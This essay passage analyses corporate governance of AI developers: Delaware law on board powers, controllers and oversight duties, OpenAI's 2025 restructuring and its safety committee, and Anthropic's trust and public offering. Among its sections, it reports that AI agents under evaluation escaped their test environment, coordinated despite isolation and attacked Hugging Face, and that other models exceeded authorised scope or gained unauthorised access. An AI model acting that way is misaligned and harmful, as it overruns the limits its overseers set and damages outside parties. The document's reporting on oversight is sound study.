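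In February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled largely for the fund. The court said that section 141(a) applies to internal governance arrangements but not to external commercial agreements, such as a bank loan that forbids the borrower to take on more debt. It found that the Moelis agreement was an internal governance arrangement, and that five of the eight challenged provisions were void because they directly restricted the board's freedom to manage.

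Many companies had similar agreements, and the Delaware legislature added section 122(18) before the appeal was decided. The section, which took effect on August 1, 2024, lets a corporation agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of specified "persons or bodies". The board decides what the company must receive in return. A term is unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the charter or would be illegal if included in the charter.

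The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision on January 20, 2026, but only because the fund had sued too late. The court held that the provisions were voidable, not void, because the company could have achieved the same result lawfully, for example by amending its charter, as Reed Smith notes. Laches, which bars claims after unreasonable delay, could therefore apply, and it defeated the fund's claim, which arose when the company signed in 2014. The court also vacated a $6 million award of legal fees. It did not decide whether the provisions were valid and, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026), also avoided the substance of section 122(18).

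For the hypothetical developer, section 122(18) offers a way to create the release panel without touching the charter. The company could promise its nonprofit parent not to release any model without the panel's consent:

> The Company shall not release any model until the Release Panel has consented in writing.

The parent can be the other party to the contract because it holds stock. The panel's members apparently need not hold any, since the statute lists stockholders and directors only as examples of whose consent a contract may require. Section 141(a) lets a charter take decisions away from the board, so the clause would be lawful in a charter and is therefore lawful in the contract too. The contract could not waive the directors' duty of loyalty, because a charter could not do so either.

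If the managers tried to release a model without the parent's consent, the parent could sue for breach of contract. It would need an injunction, because it would have little financial loss to claim afterwards. Investors who disliked the veto would have to challenge it promptly, since the *Moelis* ruling makes an old agreement of this kind hard to attack. The directors would still owe their fiduciary duties when they signed the contract, because section 122(18) removes a conflict with section 141(a) but does not mention loyalty or care.

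A university laboratory or government testing institute that owned no stock could not use section 122(18). It could presumably buy a share, or it could argue under the 2024 distinction that its contract was an external commercial agreement. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected that distinction. The argument would be strong for a cloud provider that refused to run untested models, because it would be setting terms for its own service, but weaker for an institute whose only interest in the contract was a veto over releases.

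### What a controlling stockholder owes when it votes

Even without a veto, the parent could replace the directors who refuse the delay. Laster (2024), in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, considered the limits on a controlling stockholder's power. Edward Lampert controlled a retailer with two businesses, Hometown, which lost money every year, and Outlet, which had just made its first profit in four years. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate Hometown over eight weeks and keep Outlet, and valued the combined plan at up to $9.58 a share. Lampert thought the liquidation would raise less than the committee expected and lead to claims the committee had overlooked. He used his votes to amend the bylaws so that the board would have to approve the liquidation twice, 30 business days apart, and he removed two of the committee's members.

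Some Delaware decisions suggested that a controller could vote its stock however it liked, while others imposed duties without defining them. Laster concluded that a controller may refuse to vote for a change, or vote against one, without owing the other stockholders anything. If it votes to change the status quo, it must not harm the company or the minority knowingly or through gross negligence. Directors owe more, because they must actively promote the company's interests. A controller that directs what the company does, rather than just voting its stock, takes on the same duties as a director. The parent would therefore face a stricter standard for telling the directors to delay the release than for voting them out.

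Laster reviewed Lampert's votes under enhanced scrutiny. Lampert had to prove that he honestly pursued a legitimate objective, had a reasonable basis for his concern and used reasonable means. He succeeded, because Laster believed his testimony and agreed with him about the liquidation. After the votes, Lampert bought out the minority for a base price of $2.25 a share, which Laster found unfair. Lampert had to pay an additional $1.78 a share, which came to about $18.3 million.

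Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that the decision left open which standard applies when a controller changes the status quo on a "clear day", before any dispute arises. A parent company that wants a bylaw requiring extra approval for risky releases would be wise to adopt it a year before a contested launch rather than in the same week.

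Laster reasoned that section 102(b)(7) could not excuse controllers from damages, since it covers only directors and officers, but in 2025 SB 21 gave controllers similar protection. Under section 144(d)(5) of the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder owes damages only for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or an improper personal benefit. If the parent replaced the board because of a sloppy risk assessment, the investors could still ask a court to reverse the change, but they could not recover damages from the parent.

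### A controller with no money at stake

Laster observed that Lampert "had the most to lose as a stockholder", which made his account more believable. A trust whose trustees own no stock could not reassure a court in this way, and a nonprofit whose purpose is safety could do so less than Lampert did.

A body with no economic stake can still be a controlling stockholder under SB 21, because none of the tests in section 144(e)(2) requires a right to dividends or profits. The section covers anyone who controls a majority of the votes for directors, or who has the right "by contract or otherwise" to cause the election of a majority of directors. It also covers some holders of at least a third of the votes who have managerial authority. This definition applies only to section 144, but a judge deciding what a safety trust owes under the *Sears* rules would probably also start from the trust's power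 to choose the board.

The rules on controlling stockholders fit a trust with no economic stake less well. Courts distrust a controller mainly because it may take more than its share of the company's value, and they are reassured if it will lose money when the company does. A trust with no economic stake isn't tempted to take more than its share, but it also has no investment to lose. Investors challenging a transaction would therefore have to show that the trust gained some other benefit. Section 144(e)(3) would help them a little, because its definition of a controlling stockholder transaction includes one that gives the controller a "financial or other benefit" that the other stockholders do not share. Investors could argue that advancing the trust's mission is such a benefit. The trust could answer that everyone, including the stockholders, benefits from a lower risk of disaster. The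 trust seems to have the better case when the charter names that mission, since the investors bought stock in a company that had promised to pursue it.

Intentional harm would be a greater worry for the parent, because if it replaces the board to obtain the delay, it knows that its vote will cost the company $4 billion. In an ordinary corporation, the parent would have to argue that caution is profitable in the long run, and Laster insisted that a fiduciary prove it actually held the objective it relies on in court. If the parent discussed only the danger to the public in its May emails, it cannot claim in December that it was protecting the company's reputation with customers.

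In a public benefit corporation, the parent could give its real reason, because the company exists partly to produce the public benefit. But section 365(b) protects the balancing decisions of "a director" and does not mention controlling stockholders. The parent would be safest electing directors who share its concerns and leaving the release decision to them, since the statute would protect them, but it would then have to accept their decision or replace them too.

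### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law requires every board to oversee its company, even without a special clause in the charter. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, Allen, the judge who decided *USACafes*, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. Goodwin (2019) explains that a plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or disregarded red flags. A charter cannot protect directors from liability for bad faith, so those who lose such a case may have to pay damages themselves.

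For years these claims rarely got far. One exception was the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts that a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

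The directors pointed out that the company had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the court's reply that nominal compliance did not imply that the board itself had any system for monitoring safety. Managers reported to the board on operations but, according to JD Supra, decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for an issue "essential and mission critical" to the company, and let the claim go forward.

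In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court allowed claims against the directors to proceed, and the parties later settled for $237.5 million.

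An AI developer's board should assume that model safety is as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. To be reasonably secure, it should make a committee responsible for safety, put safety on the agenda at fixed intervals, and require managers to report bad test results and serious incidents whether or not they think the board needs to hear about them. The minutes should show that the directors discussed these reports. If the chief executive could decide whether the safety staff's request for a three-month delay reached the board, the arrangement would look too much like Blue Bell's.

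Winning such a claim is still hard. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* describes the bar as high but not insurmountable, and Jones Day did not think *Marchand* had changed the law much. The plaintiffs in *Marchand* and the Boeing case had only survived motions to dismiss, a stage at which courts assume the allegations are true. AI developers may also have a defence that Blue Bell lacked. Food safety is heavily regulated, and the court in *Marchand* described the issue as one of compliance. Where no law sets a safety standard for a model, directors can argue that they misjudged a business risk, and Delaware judges seldom hold anyone liable for that.

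The duty also concerns whether directors are attentive, not what they decide. If the developer's board listens to the safety staff, asks sensible questions and releases the model anyway, a *Caremark* claim will probably fail even if the disaster happens. If the board has no reporting system, the claim might succeed, but stockholders bring it on the company's behalf and the damages reflect the company's losses. In the invented example, those losses are at most $50 billion of the $500 billion, and no group of directors could pay more than a tiny fraction of either sum.

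## OpenAI's rule for safety decisions since October 2025

OpenAI's present charter goes beyond the ordinary duty to watch for danger by limiting what directors may consider when they decide safety questions. A committee of the nonprofit parent can also stop a release that those directors would allow. OpenAI accepted both terms in negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

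### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 deal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its LLC into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own some of the stock and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the business than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their oversight of the business, because they could oversee it only through the nonprofit that controlled it.

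Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, after news of the plan came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the bank whose agreement with its founder led to the ruling discussed earlier. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI agreed in May 2025, and the three sides settled the terms over the following months. Bonta's office and OpenAI recorded them in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a similar Statement of No Objection the next day. OpenAI then replaced the LLC with OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

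The table compares the three arrangements, using Not For Private Gain's figures for the nonprofit's financial stake.

| | LLC, until October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security issues |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
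| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

The Foundation has less authority than the nonprofit had under the LLC. It owns a larger share of the business but gave up its claim to profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain called it unlikely that the new stake and the warrant were worth as much as what the nonprofit had held before. The Foundation also lost some leverage over Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

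### Class N stock

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which nobody else holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors for as long as it keeps this stock, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, and to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval for most new kinds of stock that vote on directors, and for charter amendments that would harm the Class N holder in particular. These powers don't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so it would still control the company even if new investment diluted that stake from 26% to 5%.

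Investors could resist by removing directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter also gives this power to two-thirds of the stockholders, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the stockholders other than the Foundation have 74% of the votes and need about 67%. Microsoft, which owned about 27% after the restructuring according to Fortune (2026), would have to join with nearly all the rest. Together they could remove a director who had insisted on the three-month delay. But the Foundation would appoint the replacement and could choose someone just as cautious, so the investors could disrupt the board without taking it over.

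The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. It must give the California attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice gives him time to object or sue, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

### The mission-only rule

The charter requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues". The memorandum adds that they may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The directors balance stockholders' returns against other interests in all other decisions, as in any PBC. Not For Private Gain had warned in May 2025 that the directors would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed this statutory default. The mission-only rule changes the default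 for safety and security decisions. The group regretted that the rule does not clearly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

An ordinary PBC's board could refuse the three-month delay because it considered the $4 billion cost to stockholders too high. OpenAI's directors would breach the charter if they refused for that reason, and recording the reason in the minutes would document the breach.

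However, the rule excludes investors' interests without requiring directors to put safety first. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so a director who considers only the mission may count benefits as well as dangers. Suppose customers would gain $6 billion (another invented figure) from having the model three months earlier. If the delay lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points, it is worth $10 billion to the world and the board should wait. If it lowers the risk by half a point, it is worth $2.5 billion, and even a board that cared nothing for profit should release the model without waiting.

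A director might also defend profit as a means to the mission, arguing that the $4 billion would pay for safety research or that OpenAI has to stay at the cutting edge, as its published Charter of principles states. Others at OpenAI treat wide access as a safeguard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a safer future is one in which power is widely distributed and more people can help society adapt to AI. A director who agrees with them has a non-financial reason to release early.

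The rule does seem to exclude one such argument, that the loss would leave the Foundation with less to spend on curing diseases. If the company's value fell by the full $4 billion, the Foundation's stake would shrink by about $1 billion. But the Foundation is a stockholder, so its interest in avoiding that loss is also a stockholder's pecuniary interest. The release panel in the invented clause was told to disregard lost revenue altogether, a stricter instruction that would also have ruled out the argument about funding research.

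The directors may consider only the mission, so its wording matters more than a mission statement's usually does. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, but the short version that OpenAI uses does not mention safety. Ebrahim argues in Fortune that OpenAI signalled that profits now come before safety when it dropped such wording from its mission statement. That reads too much into the change, because OpenAI also agreed to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and to apply the Charter, which includes long-term safety among its principles. However, the Charter also lists technical leadership, and it is not part of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Directors will not find a clear instruction to prefer safety when it conflicts with technical leadership.

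### Whether a charter can forbid balancing

The PBC statute requires directors to balance three interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider two of those interests when deciding safety questions. The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of a corporation except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

Supporters of the clause can argue from that exception that if a charter can remove a decision from the board entirely, it should also be able to leave the decision with the board and limit the reasons for it. OpenAI's charter could have given release decisions to a committee of the Foundation instead of the directors. Laster's opinion in the Meta case also supports them, since he accepted that a charter can redirect directors' duties. The investors have little reason to claim surprise, because the clause was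 in the charter when they received their stock.

An investor could answer that section 141(a) concerns who manages the company, while the balancing duty in section 365(a) concerns how a PBC's directors must manage it, and that the more specific section would normally prevail. The best reply is probably the earlier one, that directors have to balance interests across the business as a whole, and OpenAI's directors still weigh stockholders' returns when they set prices, raise money or buy other companies.

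That reply is persuasive for a narrow category of decisions, but less so as the category grows. If "safety and security" covered most of what an AI developer does, the stockholders' interests would count in very few decisions, and a judge would find it harder to say that the directors were still balancing. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to read the phrase narrowly even if they want the rule to survive.

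If a court struck down the clause, the directors would return to the statutory balancing duty. That duty would still protect them if they chose to wait three months, but they could again refuse the delay for the stockholders' sake. The Foundation's committee could still stop the release, because that power comes from the Foundation's contract with the company.

### What the committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is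 safe enough to release.

This improves on a clause that only ranks safety above profit, because someone other than the company's managers decides whether safety requires a delay. The committee's chair is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair throughout. He can observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors.

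The committee could also get considerable technical help. Under a support agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. The Foundation could use the agreement to get a team of engineers to test each model for the committee.

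In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so critics may read too much into the remark, but it is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

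### The three-month delay under the new terms

Suppose the safety staff at OpenAI ask for the three-month delay. The memorandum gives them no right to take that request to the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Kolter has testified that models come to his committee for a final review, so the committee would probably consider the release anyway, but it might not hear the staff's objection. Kolter's right to information covers what the company's directors receive, so it would not extend to a report that managers had kept from the directors.

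Staff could approach the committee, but they might fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published a letter to its safety oversight groups. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers also said the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That would be a problem whatever the reason for the dismissals, because a committee of part-time directors depends on people who are willing to disagree openly.

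If the request reaches OpenAI Group's board, the directors must ignore the stockholders' share of the $4 billion. They can order the delay and record that the company will never recover the money. Investors would have a very weak case against them because the charter forbids the directors to consider investors' returns.

The SSC can order the three-month delay even if the board prefers to release the model. It does not have to show that the model crossed a risk threshold, and the memorandum does not require it to prove that the benefits of waiting exceed the costs. If the managers released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract or replace the directors.

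If the SSC sides with the managers, the model comes out on schedule. The committee's members owe a duty to the mission, but they can reasonably believe that an early release serves it. The public terms also leave open what happens if the committee has not answered by the launch date. A right of approval suggests that the company must wait, but a power to halt releases suggests it may go ahead until the committee stops it. The contract presumably resolves this, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement, so outsiders could not check.

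### The missing definition

OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum clarifies this only in part, by applying the mission-only rule to all actions and decisions that the SSC's members take in that capacity. The committee can therefore bring a doubtful matter under the rule by acting on it. A nonpublic September 2024 resolution sets out more of the committee's authority, including oversight of the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment".

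Decisions that the committee never sees are the greater problem. Managers might move a launch from September to June and describe this as a change to the sales calendar. Or they might cut the safety team's computing budget by a third, so that the tests in the three-month plan would take four and a half months. Both choices affect safety, but either could reach the board as a commercial decision, to which the ordinary balancing duty applies. Whoever classifies a decision may thus determine whether the directors can consider profit.

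### Two boards with mostly the same members

According to the advocacy review *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They must serve the mission when acting as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must balance it with the stockholders' interests on most subjects. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on the difference between these duties, provided by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer.

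The overlap weakens the Foundation's control more than the investors' power to remove directors does. If the company's board rejected the three-month delay for a bad reason, the Foundation could replace it, but the nine directors on both boards would have to vote to replace themselves. They also make up most of the board that the SSC belongs to. The memorandum requires advance notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not mention changes to its membership, and only the chair has to stay off the company's board. A majority that wanted a more compliant committee could probably appoint one without changing the committee's authority.

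Some directors also have business interests that could affect their judgment. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold personal stakes. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets that board judge whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. The rule limits the reasons directors may act on, but a court would usually see only the reasons they recorded, so a director who privately hopes a launch will help another of his companies can vote for it and give a reason based on the mission.

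The Foundation has its own financial incentive. Its warrant entitles it to more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. I think the overlap between the boards is a more serious problem, because the SSC's members would not personally receive the shares. Still, the Foundation would lose money if caution kept the stock from reaching that threshold.

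### The committee's record and the Hugging Face incident

When the restructuring took effect, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026, when he testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted.

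These delays show that the committee's approval is more than a formality. But Not For Private Gain's account of Kolter's testimony does not specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the mission-only rule, since the committee already existed in 2024. The delays may also have been short, and a company that accepts a week's delay might react differently to one that costs it $4 billion.

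A much harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from the investigations. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

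The decisions to continue on June 27 and to resume on July 7 were about safety and security by any sensible definition. But the mission-only rule binds the board, and the published timeline attributes the first decision to the staff who responded to the activity. The rule has no practical effect on such a decision unless someone refers it to the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. If its members had been told, they are now overseeing an investigation into events they were involved in.

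The harm also occurred during testing, when there was no release to stop. The SSC's authority extends to model development, so it could have demanded better isolation or an end to the evaluations, but only if it had heard about the problem within days. The invented release panel could not have helped either, because it has no powers until a release is planned. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally.

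### The pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI gave up time and money after the incident. In August 2026 it paused some training and evaluation as its next model, Astra, approached "critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. On August 18 it announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and, according to AFP, began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3.

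Shortly before that release, Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for designating Astra as critical and then choosing the protections as it went along. OpenAI had said it would update the framework with safeguards for the critical level before any model reached that level. The group credits OpenAI with recognising the problem and promising an update. The criticism still seems fair, because people who write safeguards while a finished model is waiting have a strong reason to decide that their existing safeguards are enough.

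In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wrote in a November 30 essay that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The shelved release is the closest real parallel to the three-month delay, because OpenAI held back a nearly finished product after its own tests had gone badly.

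These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence of its charter's effect. By September, OpenAI's own models had carried out a widely publicised attack, California was investigating the company, and its customers had reason to be nervous, so the directors of an ordinary corporation could have approved the same pauses to protect its long-term value. The mission-only rule would matter most when caution would hurt the business and no scandal had yet made it commercially sensible. No public case from OpenAI's first year under the rule clearly fits that description.

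### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board and the SSC on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, and two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the other nine. But the SSC is smaller than the board, and a member who understands the tests can influence its decisions by asking for the right data.

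Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He cautioned that these figures were his personal judgment and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the committee took it. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

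The rule's result depends heavily on who applies it. A committee member who shares Christiano's estimate of the risk will probably want the three-month delay even if it lowers that risk only slightly, while a colleague who thinks the danger is remote can sincerely apply the same rule and approve the launch.

### OpenAI's account and California's lawsuit

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says it has strengthened its controls on agents, isolated its tests better and spent more on detecting misbehaviour. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for this work include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. If the assessors report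 to the SSC as well as to management, they could supply the independent evidence that part-time directors lack.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation on the same day. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they tested models they knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that they missed or ignored signs of the agents' escape. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*) and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

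OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has been open about its failures. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which supports its first point. But unlike OpenAI, neither company promised two attorneys general that its directors would consider only its mission on safety issues.

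If Bonta is right about the culture, OpenAI may well have broken the mission-only rule. But he sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a court could decide the case without interpreting the rule.

### The annual report and a public offering

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. When Not For Private Gain completed its review in September 2026, the first report had not appeared and was due within about two months. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include the contract's wording on safety and security, a list of each time the SSC had delayed a model, and an explanation of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report about medical research and free access to ChatGPT, as long as it showed some progress.

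OpenAI reportedly plans an initial public offering in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the offering. American securities law generally requires a company going public to file its charter and material contracts and to warn investors about risks to their money. The SSC is plainly such a risk, because it can halt the company's main product under a rule that forbids directors to consider stockholders' returns. OpenAI would therefore probably have to describe the committee's powers to investors in more detail than it has given the public.

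## Anthropic's trust and its founders' company

OpenAI's Foundation owns about a quarter of the business it oversees, while at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trustees who are not supposed to own any of the company choose most of its directors. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure in which seven founders cast just over half of the votes on most stockholder matters through a company. If the trustees wanted the three-month delay and the founders did not, the outcome would depend on how the two groups divide the board seats and on whether the founders could get rid of the trust.

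### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose charter commits it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors of a PBC may lawfully settle most safety disputes either way, so the choice of directors matters a great deal. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how the trust works. All three helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their paper is more reliable on the trust's terms than on whether the design is a good one.

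The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of the five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share has grown to four.

The LTBT is a purpose trust with five voting trustees, who must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statute requires directors to strike much the same balance. Trustees deciding whether to support the three-month delay would therefore have to give some weight to the $4 billion, whereas OpenAI's mission-only rule requires directors to disregard investors' returns.

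Anthropic's founders apparently saw little conflict between safety and profit. According to Morley and colleagues, they believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A trustee who shares this belief will regard part of the $4 billion as money for safety and will be harder to persuade that Anthropic should wait.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive, and each serves one year at a time. Short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has stopped paying attention, but also one who has become troublesome, which is why the invented release panel had five-year terms.

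The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect a customer's confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

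The lawyers also gave investors a way to overrule the trustees. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe. The required supermajority grows over time because they expected a firm commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

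When loops examined the charter Anthropic amended in September 2026, it contained no such override. It let the company convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only if the trust agreed. The author inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. That seems likely, because Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would take away its special rights. The trustees could therefore block an ordinary amendment, but they would have less ground to resist a procedure in the agreement that created the trust.

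### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell stock to the public, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
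| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

"General matters" are those that go to the stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

Anthropic offered only Class A shares to the public. It priced them at $83 each on November 18, above the expected range (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). They began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that they opened at $111.50 and that the company was worth around $2 trillion that day, counting all the shares it may have to issue. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3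 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic.

Class N shares keep large business partners from voting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, names Google and Amazon among the holders. Amazon therefore cannot vote against a director who favours caution. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

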